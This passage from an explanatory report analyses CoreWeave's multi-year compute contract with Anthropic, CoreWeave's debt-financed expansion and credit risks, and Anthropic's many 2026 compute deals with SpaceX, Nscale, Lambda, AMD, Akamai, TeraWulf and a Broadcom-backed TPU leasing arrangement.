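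CoreWeave had also begun to sell tools for customers that use several clouds. On the May call Intrator described a network link to Google Cloud, developed with Google, and storage with no fees for moving data out. Such fees can make it expensive to send large files between clouds, which Anthropic has to do whenever it puts a new model on every supplier's machines. It isn't known whether Anthropic uses either service.

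Anthropic signed at a bad time for buyers, since rents for Nvidia's older A100, H100 and H200 chips had all risen during the first quarter. Intrator said CoreWeave set its prices high enough to cover the rising cost of components. A multi-year contract protects Anthropic if rents keep rising, but if rents fall, it commits Anthropic to prices set during a shortage. The undisclosed terms might allow price changes or early termination, so the size of this risk is unclear.

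### What CoreWeave gained

CoreWeave had long depended on one customer. Microsoft provided about 67% of its revenue, according to The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude*, which described the new contract as a way to spread this risk. The dependence was already shrinking. CoreWeave's quarterly report shows that its largest customer, probably Microsoft, provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier, and its second-largest provided 20%. Anthropic did not contribute to this change because its capacity had not yet come online.

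CoreWeave's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, is a better guide to future revenue. It stood at $99.4 billion at the end of March. The table compares that sum with the known value of some of its contracts. Each contract's share of the backlog is approximate, because CoreWeave had already earned part of the revenue from the older contracts and Meta had placed further orders.

| Customer | Value of known contracts | Approximate share of backlog |
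|---|---|---|
| Meta | $35 billion | 35% |
| OpenAI | $22.4 billion | 23% |
| Anthropic, if the rumour is right | $6.8 billion | 7% |
| Jane Street (first-quarter order only) | $6 billion | 6% |

Meta's order of 9 April raised its total commitment to CoreWeave from $14.2 billion to about $35 billion and ran to December 2032, Forbes reported. The order was three times the rumoured value of Anthropic's contract. According to Alpha Spread, the largest customer's share of CoreWeave's backlog fell from 85% at the start of 2025 to no more than 35% late that year. After Meta's order the largest share was again around 35%, so although Anthropic's contract added a customer, the backlog was hardly less concentrated than before.

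It also left CoreWeave dependent on a single industry. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would all need less capacity if demand for AI fell. CoreWeave is better protected if customers move from one AI company to another, because it now rents to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Through 2032, Nvidia must also buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused, under a $6.3 billion agreement reported in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

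The contract also gave CoreWeave its "nine of the leading ten" marketing claim. In the release it did not list the ten or explain how it had ranked them. On the May call, Intrator described the group as the ten AI leaders "outside of China", a condition missing from the April release. The count also does not reflect contract size, so a company that rents a few hundred GPUs could count as much as Meta.

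CoreWeave's shares rose by as much as 13% on 10 April and closed 11% higher at $102. With about 527 million shares, that added about $5 billion to its market value. CoreWeave aims to keep about a quarter of a contract's revenue after direct costs. On a $6.8 billion contract, that would be only $1.7 billion over the whole term, before interest and overheads. Investors may have expected the deal to grow, or taken it as a sign that other AI companies would sign too. Some of the rise could also have been a delayed response to Meta's order.

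### After April

As of early December 2026, CoreWeave and Anthropic do not appear to have announced an expansion or confirmed that the first capacity is online. That capacity may already be running, because cloud companies often start deliveries without announcing them.

CoreWeave's later results don't show whether Anthropic expanded the agreement. CoreWeave's backlog rose from $99.4 billion at the end of March to the $104 billion that Gerut reported in August. Adding the $2.6 billion of revenue it earned in between implies about $7 billion of new contracts from all customers. A second Anthropic contract as large as the rumoured first one would have accounted for nearly all of that. The backlog grew by about another $28 billion by the autumn, which would leave plenty of room for an expansion, but there is no evidence that any of the increase came from Anthropic.

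Anthropic kept buying Nvidia capacity, mostly from other suppliers. On 1 September, Kitson (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* that Anthropic had agreed to pay Lambda, another neocloud, $35 billion over six years. That is about five times the rumoured value of the CoreWeave contract. CoreWeave may have had too little to offer, since its near-term capacity was almost sold out by then.

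## How CoreWeave builds and pays for the capacity it rents out

CoreWeave usually signs a customer first, then builds the capacity with money it borrows against that customer's payments. Cash from its own operations covers little of the cost. Between July and September 2026, they produced about $2 billion, while CoreWeave paid $9.4 billion for equipment, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

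### From signed contract to repaid loan

CoreWeave signs a customer contract before it borrows because lenders want to know whose money will repay them. It can then arrange a delayed-draw term loan, which it takes in stages. Ehsan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that the money stays in escrow, an account held by a third party, until CoreWeave has equipment to pay for. CoreWeave repays the loan in instalments and pledges the GPUs as collateral. Lenders also have first claim on the cash from each deal, according to *CoreWeave*, a study of the filed contracts by Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

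CoreWeave also needs a building with power, which it often leases from a developer that may have borrowed too. In June 2026 Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% to pay for a data centre that CoreWeave will use, as Stan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. CoreWeave pays its rent out of what its customer pays, so one customer's payments can support both CoreWeave's debt and the developer's.

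Once the building is ready, CoreWeave installs the Nvidia systems and makes them available to the customer. It earns revenue only after the customer accepts the capacity. From then on, it uses that revenue to pay its running costs and lenders, and keeps what is left.

How much money CoreWeave has left after paying its lenders depends heavily on the interest rate. In this invented example, a customer pays $300 million a year for five years. The equipment costs $900 million, and rent, power and staff cost $45 million a year. Over the five years, a quarter of the revenue is left after these direct costs, in line with CoreWeave's target. CoreWeave borrows $810 million, or 90% of the equipment cost, and repays it in five equal yearly payments.

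| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment ($m) | Left for CoreWeave each year ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 198 | 57 |
| 10% | 214 | 41 |
| 15% | 242 | 13 |
| 18% | 259 | −4 |

At 15%, CoreWeave would put in $90 million of its own money and get back $67 million over five years. The contract would lose money unless CoreWeave could still rent out the chips afterwards.

### Why the customer's name matters

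Rating agencies rate CoreWeave's own debt below investment grade (junk). But some of its loans have investment-grade ratings because of the customer behind them, so insurers restricted to safer debt can buy them. The table shows four of these loans. Most of the terms come from Burns (2026), *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, and from 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), a Chinese report on the latest loan.

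| Loan | Size | Interest | Contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | Benchmark rate plus 4 points | The terms name OpenAI |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | About 5.9% on one part, benchmark plus 2.25 points on the rest | Reportedly Meta's |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Benchmark plus 5.5 points | Contracts of about three years on average |
| December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Benchmark plus 3 points | Meta's |

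The March and December loans are the investment-grade ones. Investors offered more than $10 billion for the December loan, although CoreWeave's other debt was trading at distressed prices.

The August loan is riskier for lenders because it runs for about five years, two years longer than the average contract behind it (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). In the example above, at 7% interest, CoreWeave would still owe $357 million after three years. If the customer left then, CoreWeave would have to rent the chips to someone else for at least 81% of the old price to cover its loan payments and running costs.

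The customer also affects how much CoreWeave can borrow. Under one earlier loan, lenders advanced 90% on one class of contract and 75% on the next. Cape Fear notes that these classes reportedly correspond to Microsoft and OpenAI.

Neither company has disclosed whether a loan depends on Anthropic's contract. Lenders probably see Anthropic as more like OpenAI than Meta or Microsoft, because it is young and lost money in the third quarter. If so, CoreWeave would have to put in more of its own money, charge Anthropic more or ask it to pay partly in advance.

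### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and customer

Nvidia sells CoreWeave its GPUs, owns some of its shares and has agreed to buy capacity that other customers leave unused. If Nvidia's investment or its promise to buy spare capacity helps CoreWeave borrow, CoreWeave can order more Nvidia chips.

The promise to buy unused capacity works like insurance for lenders, but its $6.3 billion value is less than 5% of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog in September 2026.

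Nvidia may soon do more to fund CoreWeave. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that most of the capital the company needs in 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Noah Smith would probably call this vendor finance, because CoreWeave's customers want the chips. It still leaves CoreWeave dependent on Nvidia, whose sales would fall if demand for AI chips fell, which is when CoreWeave would need the most help.

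### Why a neocloud can be quick

CoreWeave can save time by leasing a building that a developer has already started. It installs only Nvidia's systems, so the work is much the same at each site. Installation takes one to two months once a building has power. Borrowing against each contract also lets CoreWeave grow faster than its profits would allow.

Unlike the hyperscalers, CoreWeave has no AI models of its own that compete with customers for new capacity. Nvidia also has a reason to supply companies like CoreWeave promptly, because Amazon and Google design chips that compete with Nvidia's. This does not prove that CoreWeave gets Nvidia's chips sooner.

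These advantages don't always make a neocloud faster. Anthropic expected useful amounts of Trainium capacity within three months of its April contract with Amazon, while CoreWeave promised only that its first capacity would arrive "later this year". A neocloud is faster when it has a powered building available, and by 2026 CoreWeave had few to spare. In the third quarter it added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of working capacity. That left it with more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract and just over 1.7 gigawatts running.

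### A late building in 2025

Leasing from developers also makes CoreWeave dependent on their schedules. In November 2025 it said an outside developer was behind schedule on a data centre (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave could not install servers in the unfinished building, and it cut its planned capital spending for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion.

The customer accepted later delivery, and CoreWeave extended the contract. CoreWeave kept its total revenue from the contract but would receive it later. The customer had to wait for computing power it had planned to use. Extra time at the end of a contract does little to make up for the delay when a company is short of chips now, especially as newer chips may outperform the rented ones by then.

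Most of the contracts behind CoreWeave's backlog need more buildings like these. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub expects grid connections, transmission lines and permits to be the hard part in India and Indonesia, and CoreWeave controls none of these.

### Growth and losses

CoreWeave had $5.13 billion in revenue in 2025 and ended the year with a backlog of $66.8 billion, 13 times that revenue. By the end of September 2026, the backlog had nearly doubled. The table compares CoreWeave's third quarters, using the company's results and interest figures from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

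| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.36 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest | $310 million | $846 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 23% |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $55.6 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Years to earn the backlog at that quarter's pace | 10 | 9 |

CoreWeave's revenue grew by 168% and its interest by 173%, so interest did not fall as a share of revenue. Its operating profit in the latest quarter was $207 million, less than 25% of the interest it owed.

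CoreWeave's interest costs will probably grow. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026) to almost $47 billion three months later. At its average interest rate of 7.9%, that debt costs about $3.7 billion a year, or a quarter of revenue at the third quarter's pace. CoreWeave expected interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter.

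Higher prices explain some of the improvement in operating profit. Managers put July's increase at roughly a quarter for the whole product range, with a further 10% before the end of September. Rents for the older Ampere and Hopper GPUs were 30% to 50% higher than in the second quarter. This weakens the common argument against GPU clouds that chips lose their earning power long before their owners have paid for them. But the increases came during a shortage, and CoreWeave credited part of its better margin to short-term contracts, whose prices would fall first if supply caught up.

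### Customers as lenders

Customers have begun to pay for more of the construction. In the third quarter CoreWeave's deferred revenue, the money it has received for services it has not yet provided, rose by $2.13 billion. That was more than the cash its operations produced, so without these advance payments its operations would have used cash. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including more than $3 billion for equipment already running.

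The $9 billion could cover the rest of CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026. The company planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion that year and reported $30.65 billion through September, which left roughly $6 billion to $8 billion for the last quarter. But it probably still owed money for earlier equipment, because it reported $14.5 billion of capital spending in the third quarter and paid only $9.4 billion in cash.

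Advance payments have drawbacks for both sides. CoreWeave gets the money early but still has to pay for power and staff when it later provides the service. It may also be able to borrow less, because under some of its loans, a contract's value excludes what the customer has already paid. The customer takes on some of a lender's risk, since it could lose money if CoreWeave failed before delivering. Anthropic and CoreWeave have not said whether Anthropic paid anything in advance.

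### The argument over the debt

In April 2026 investors still wanted CoreWeave's debt, and the company enlarged a bond sale, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). By mid-October, bonds it had issued in June to yield 9.675% were yielding about 15%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so buyers were demanding a much higher return for the risk. On 14 October, CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no clear trigger for that day's fall, though a high inflation figure had just pushed up interest rates generally.

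Intrator told staff that day that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of technology company and act irrationally. Burns reported that analysts at Goldman Sachs argued investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating the returns on its computing equipment. The lenders behind the December loan agreed at least in part, since they expect Meta's payments to cover what they are owed.

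George Schultze, who founded the investment firm Schultze Asset Management and specialises in distressed companies, disagrees. He called CoreWeave's finances "'Exhibit One' for overleveraged balance sheets", meaning it has borrowed too much for its size, and thinks it may run out of lenders and have to sell shares. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the research firm PitchBook, said investors worried that companies would have to refinance debt at "punishingly high rates". An analyst quoted by Dina described CoreWeave as "a structurally challenged business".

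The price of insurance against default also reached an alarming level in late November, a record 13.14% of the insured sum per year. If bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, as traders commonly assume, that price implies a 22% chance of default each year (13.14 divided by the 60% lost) and about a 70% chance over five years. Ehsan cites estimates of 68% and of more than 70%. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for their expected losses.

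Much of the disagreement arises because people are looking at different debts. A lender with a claim on Meta's payments and on the GPUs can be fairly safe even if CoreWeave is in trouble. The owner of an ordinary CoreWeave bond has no such collateral. One of those bonds yielded 18% on the day bankers were discussing 7% to 7.5% for the new loan.

Strong customers make CoreWeave's debt safer only while CoreWeave delivers. In the contracts Cape Fear studied, customers' duty to pay depends on CoreWeave providing the service, so a delay in finishing a building can interrupt the payments lenders rely on. Lenders can claim on CoreWeave itself for $41.6 billion of its debt, or 89% of the total, so losses on one large project could spread to the rest of the company.

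The bigger weakness is CoreWeave's need for new money. Its equipment spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $7.5 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.7 billion in the first. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". Holding off avoids locking in rates of 15% or more but leaves fewer ways to pay for construction. CoreWeave has a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares, but that would raise only about $1.5 billion at the 25 November closing price of $42.57, down from $102 on the day it announced the Anthropic agreement.

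CoreWeave could respond by building less. Most of its spending is for growth, so cutting new projects would reduce its need for cash while finished data centres kept earning revenue. But it has already promised customers much of the new capacity, so cuts could hurt those still waiting for it even if CoreWeave made every loan payment.

### What trouble would mean for a customer

A customer whose capacity arrives late loses time, but it generally doesn't have to pay for capacity it hasn't received. If it has other suppliers, it can give them its most urgent work and postpone the rest. Anthropic could probably do this, because if the rumoured price of $6.8 billion is right, its CoreWeave capacity would equal only 6% to 9% of what 22V Research estimated Anthropic had at the start of 2026. A delay would still be a problem at busy times, because Anthropic's other suppliers had little capacity to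 spare.

A start-up with all its computing at CoreWeave would have no such choice. It might have to delay its next model or turn customers away until the data centre was ready. Renting elsewhere at short notice would be expensive in a shortage.

If CoreWeave became insolvent, its finished data centres would probably keep running at first. Lenders would want customers' payments to continue, and they would get more from working clusters than from used chips. Unfinished capacity would be at greater risk, since new lenders might refuse to pay for the remaining equipment. Customers with a strong alternative could leave or bargain for better terms, but others might have to accept higher prices from whoever took over.

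Adding a second neocloud would help if one building were late, but it would give less protection against financial trouble, which can affect the whole group at once. In October 2026 shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell by more than 32% on their first day of trading, and Firmus, an Australian one, shelved its share sale within three days of starting to market it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer better protection against this risk, because their other businesses produce much of the cash they spend on data centres.

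## May to October 2026: many more suppliers

In the six months after the CoreWeave agreement, Anthropic signed large contracts with at least seven other companies. The Information attributes the rush to unexpectedly high demand for two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork.

The table lists the contracts. The last column shows whether the figures come from an SEC filing, a company announcement or press reports. The two SpaceX rows overlap, because the October total includes the May contract.

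| Date in 2026 | Supplier | Chip | Length | Total | Yearly average | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | To May 2029 | About $45 billion | $15 billion | Filed by SpaceX |
| May to October | SpaceX, as amended | Nvidia GPUs | Into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | About $37 billion at full delivery | Filed by Anthropic |
| By early July | Leasing company backed by Broadcom | TPUs | – | About $35 billion of debt | – | Announced, and filed in part |
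| July | TeraWulf | None (building only) | 20 years | $19 billion | $0.95 billion | Lease filed; total from press reports |
| July | AMD | AMD GPUs (2 GW) | – | Tens of billions of dollars | – | Press reports; conditions filed by Anthropic |
| 4 August | Volta | – | 6 years | $10 billion | $1.7 billion | Reported by Bloomberg |
| 26 August | Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 6 years | $45 billion | $7.5 billion | Unnamed sources; later filed at up to $44.6 billion |
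| 31 August | Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | 6 years | $35 billion | $5.8 billion | Unnamed source; later filed at $34.9 billion |
| September | Akamai | Ordinary processors | 7 years | $11.6 billion | $1.7 billion | Announced and filed by Akamai |

### SpaceX

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also develops the Grok AI models, which compete with Claude. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

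SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that Anthropic would have access to capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX later put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a comparison of the two companies' filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the value of the full term, but only a small part of that sum was certain. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, either side could give notice after the first three months. Including the notice period, the agreement was guaranteed to last only about six months, which matches Musk's description of it as a 180-day lease. Six months at the full rate would cost $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the headline figure.

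Anthropic then rented much more, and by October it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. The monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The two companies also committed for longer. Neither can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement, or before March 2027 under another.

It isn't clear when the amended agreements end. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's spending would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029. If the agreements still end in May 2029, as the original one did, Anthropic would leave between $5.8 billion and $18.8 billion unspent.

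SpaceX's results show that a customer it calls "Customer B" provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue from July to September. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. The payments averaged about $1.7 billion a month, which is between the original rate and the rate due in December.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's amended prospectus reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the same quarter without naming the supplier. Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure was $9.86 billion, so if Bloomberg is right, about half of it went to a company that had not been a supplier in April.

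SpaceX probably accounted for a smaller share of Anthropic's computing than of its compute spending. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

### Why the deal suited both companies

Anthropic needed GPUs that were already installed, and SpaceX had them. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use SpaceX's Colossus capacity for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The announcement came on the same day Anthropic relaxed its limits on Claude Code.

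The higher price may have been worth paying, because Anthropic might have lost customers for good if it had waited for cheaper capacity. Between the second and third quarters, its compute bill rose by about $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion. It isn't possible to tell from these figures whether the SpaceX contract made a profit, since some of the extra revenue would have come without it and some of the extra compute went to research.

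Anthropic's rent helped SpaceX pay for an expensive AI business. SpaceX's AI segment had made an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). At the full May rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit since listing its shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the profit to SpaceX's AI business.

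SpaceX also kept the option of taking the GPUs back. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or that SpaceX could use it for its own models.

SpaceX's lawyers had a reason to emphasise how easily the company could replace Anthropic as a customer. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and the lawyers were explaining why SpaceX hadn't filed its contracts with Anthropic. But SpaceX's account of the shortage is plausible, since CoreWeave had almost sold out of capacity for 2026 at the time.

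SpaceX was also helping a competitor. Refusing Anthropic might have slowed Claude's growth, but SpaceX would then have had to use the GPUs itself or find another customer able to pay $15 billion a year. The most likely customers were other AI developers, most of which also compete with Grok.

Anthropic's main risk is that SpaceX ends the agreements before other capacity is ready. If SpaceX gave notice as early as it could, Anthropic would lose the capacity under one agreement by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May. Nscale's first chips and TeraWulf's building are not due until later that year. The TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom also starts in 2027, but the companies have not said in which month.

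Anthropic may want to end its SpaceX agreements before SpaceX does. It plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as the sites it leases open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX agreements first. If the replacements are late, Anthropic would probably keep paying SpaceX's higher prices.

### Three neocloud contracts in August

In August, Anthropic agreed to rent from three neoclouds for six years each. The newest, Volta, had launched about a week before Bloomberg reported its $10 billion contract, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). Volta's contract averages $1.7 billion a year, slightly more than the rumoured value of CoreWeave's.

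Nscale, a two-year-old London company, will provide Anthropic with about 460 megawatts for $45 billion. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips will start coming online in late 2027, in the first of three buildings in West Virginia. The campus is planned for about 1.35 gigawatts. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew during the summer.

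Kobie (2026) wrote in *Reports* that the first reports relied on unnamed sources and that an Nscale spokesperson could not confirm the details. Anthropic later confirmed the contract in its prospectus, valuing it at up to $44.6 billion.

Nscale has never operated on this scale. Its revenue in a recent quarter was about $100 million, while Anthropic's payments would average $1.9 billion a quarter. According to planning documents, the full campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. If costs are spread evenly across the site, Anthropic's 460 megawatts would cost about $24 billion to build. Anthropic's payments would cover this in just over three years, leaving about $21 billion for electricity, staff, interest and profit.

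Nscale must first borrow enough to build the site. It has promised Anthropic only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and Patience wrote on 19 November that Nscale had not yet found the money.

Lambda's contract with Anthropic also involves Hut 8 and Nvidia. Hut 8 is developing a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Kitson, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia will lease the building from Hut 8 and Lambda will pay Nvidia for access to it. Lambda will then install Nvidia chips and rent the computing capacity to Anthropic.

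Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. It also benefits from leasing the building because it sells the chips and gives AI companies more Nvidia capacity to rent while Google and Amazon are promoting their own accelerators. The lease probably also makes it easier for Hut 8 to borrow, because lenders would rather depend on Nvidia's rent than on a start-up's.

The arrangement was in doubt by November. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reports that Anthropic gained the right to cancel after Lambda missed a deadline, but told investors it did not currently intend to. The article says the deadline was for building the data centre. Patience calls it a lease deadline, which fits the prospectus better because its earlier version made the $34.9 billion conditional on Lambda securing a lease for the site.

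Anthropic may have another contract with Nscale or Lambda. Parekh reports that a draft of the prospectus listed up to $86 billion for the two companies together, about $6 billion more than these two contracts total.

Nvidia may not rescue neoclouds that struggle to borrow. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, described its support for them as "disciplined and selective", with commitments that apply only once a company has its own financing and working capacity. Musk had written in October that lenders had nearly stopped funding companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. He had an interest in the matter because SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers such as Anthropic, but CoreWeave's bond yields had also risen sharply that month.

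Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Global Data Center Hub. If a neocloud such as Nscale or Lambda failed to deliver a year after signing, Anthropic would have little time to order a replacement at long-term prices.

### The price of a gigawatt-year

Contract totals are hard to compare because the contracts differ in size and length. Dividing the total by the number of years and then by the power gives a price per gigawatt-year, the cost of renting one gigawatt of capacity for a year. For Nscale, $45 billion over six years is $7.5 billion a year for 0.46 gigawatts, or about $16 billion per gigawatt-year.

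| Contract | Payment per year | Power | Price per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $7.5 billion | 0.46 GW | About $16 billion |
| Lambda | $5.8 billion | About 0.35 GW | About $17 billion |
| TeraWulf (building only) | $0.95 billion | 0.401 GW | About $2.4 billion |
| SpaceX's May contract, using only Colossus 1's power | $15 billion | 0.3 GW | $50 billion (misleading) |

The power figure for Lambda comes from Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). Lambda's price is close to Nscale's, which suggests that new Nvidia capacity cost roughly $16–17 billion in the summer of 2026. CoreWeave expected to earn about $11 billion a year per gigawatt by the end of 2026, but much of its capacity uses older chips and is sold under older contracts.

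The SpaceX calculation is wrong because it divides the payment for two sites by the power of only one, 300 megawatts. It makes SpaceX's computing look three times as expensive as Nscale's.

The number of GPUs allows a rough correction. Anthropic's access grew from 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 to 325,000 across both sites. If every GPU draws the same power, they draw about 440 megawatts in total, and the price is about $34 billion per gigawatt-year. The price is lower if Colossus II has newer chips that draw more power. The remaining difference may be a premium for getting GPUs immediately and without a six-year commitment.

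Published accounts of Anthropic's filing give the price of the enlarged SpaceX agreements but not the amount of power they cover. Anthropic's payments of about $37 billion a year would buy 2.3 gigawatts at Nscale's price, or 1.1 gigawatts at $34 billion per gigawatt per year. That range is too wide to show whether SpaceX's price per gigawatt rose or fell.

Contracts can also differ in who pays for electricity. A gigawatt used constantly for a year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $440 million at an assumed 5 cents each. That would add less than 3% to Nscale's $16 billion, but almost a fifth to TeraWulf's $2.4 billion.

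### AMD's GPUs and Akamai's processors

AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and will supply two gigawatts of GPUs for Claude. Anthropic's purchases will be much larger than that investment, though Kobie calls this a "$5 billion deal". Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Bet Tens of Billions on AMD* dates the agreement to about a month before Nscale's.

"Tens of billions" is a reasonable estimate of the deal's size. The chips for Nscale's campus would cost about $35 billion per gigawatt, so two gigawatts at that price would cost $70 billion. AMD may charge less to win customers from Nvidia. Anthropic could also buy fewer chips, because the commitment depends on conditions including pricing and financing.

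AMD gives Anthropic another source of GPUs when Nvidia's are scarce. The neocloud contracts whose chips are known, those with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, all use Nvidia hardware, so a production problem at Nvidia could delay Nscale's and Lambda's sites at the same time.

Akamai's contract is for ordinary processors (CPUs). Akamai explained that Anthropic has "accelerating CPU workload demands" (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*). Accelerators run the model, but a coding assistant also has to run and test the programs it writes, usually on CPUs. As customers give Claude longer tasks, Anthropic needs more CPUs as well as more accelerators. Amazon's April contract had already included tens of millions of processor cores.

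The agreement is large for Akamai, which expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and construction to fulfil it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's average payment equals about 39% of Akamai's annual revenue. Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant, the right to buy Akamai shares on set terms. This reverses the arrangement with Amazon, Google and AMD, which bought shares in Anthropic. If the contract raises Akamai's share price, Anthropic could use the warrant to recover some of what it pays.

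### Renting the building and the chips separately

Anthropic's contracts with neoclouds provide both a building and working chips. In July, Anthropic signed a lease with TeraWulf for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, with about 401 megawatts for computing. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reports a cost of $19 billion over 20 years, with the first phase expected in the second half of 2027.

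The lease costs $2.4 billion per gigawatt-year, about a seventh as much as Nscale's service, which also includes chips. Anthropic can decide later which accelerators to install, but it will need to replace them several times because its equipment leases with Broadcom run for only five years. If demand for Claude fell in the 2030s, Anthropic could stop leasing new chips but would still owe rent on the building.

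The yearly figure is also an average. Some of Anthropic's 20-year agreements for power and data centres include annual increases, and if TeraWulf's does too, the payments will start below that average and rise above it.

TeraWulf and Hut 8 mine bitcoin, and Nscale began as part of an Australian bitcoin-mining company. CoreWeave also started in cryptocurrency. Mining companies already had sites with large power connections, which are among the hardest parts of a data centre to obtain quickly.

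Anthropic has also arranged to lease TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone took part in the financing, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt.

The leasing company uses Anthropic's rent to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, lenders could claim up to $29 billion from Broadcom. They would have to recover the remaining $6 billion another way, such as by leasing or selling the TPUs. Lenders can rely mostly on Broadcom, a much older and more profitable company than Anthropic, so the guarantee probably lowers the interest rate.

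This arrangement resembles vendor finance. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose future sales and have to cover the guaranteed debt. Broadcom has taken a similar risk by agreeing to accept notes for up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent.

The companies disclosed Anthropic's role when they announced the deal. Broadcom's SEC filing gave the amount of its guarantee, which depended on Anthropic's business, but described the user of the chips only as "a customer".

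The $35 billion was described as an initial amount. In November Cape Fear Advisors also mentioned a $63 billion vehicle called North Star, which could be an expansion of the same arrangement or a separate one.

### Did other AI companies do the same?

OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for its cloud computing and now rents from several companies, including CoreWeave. But in 2025 it still paid Microsoft close to half of its total costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Some of those payments may have been for things other than computing.

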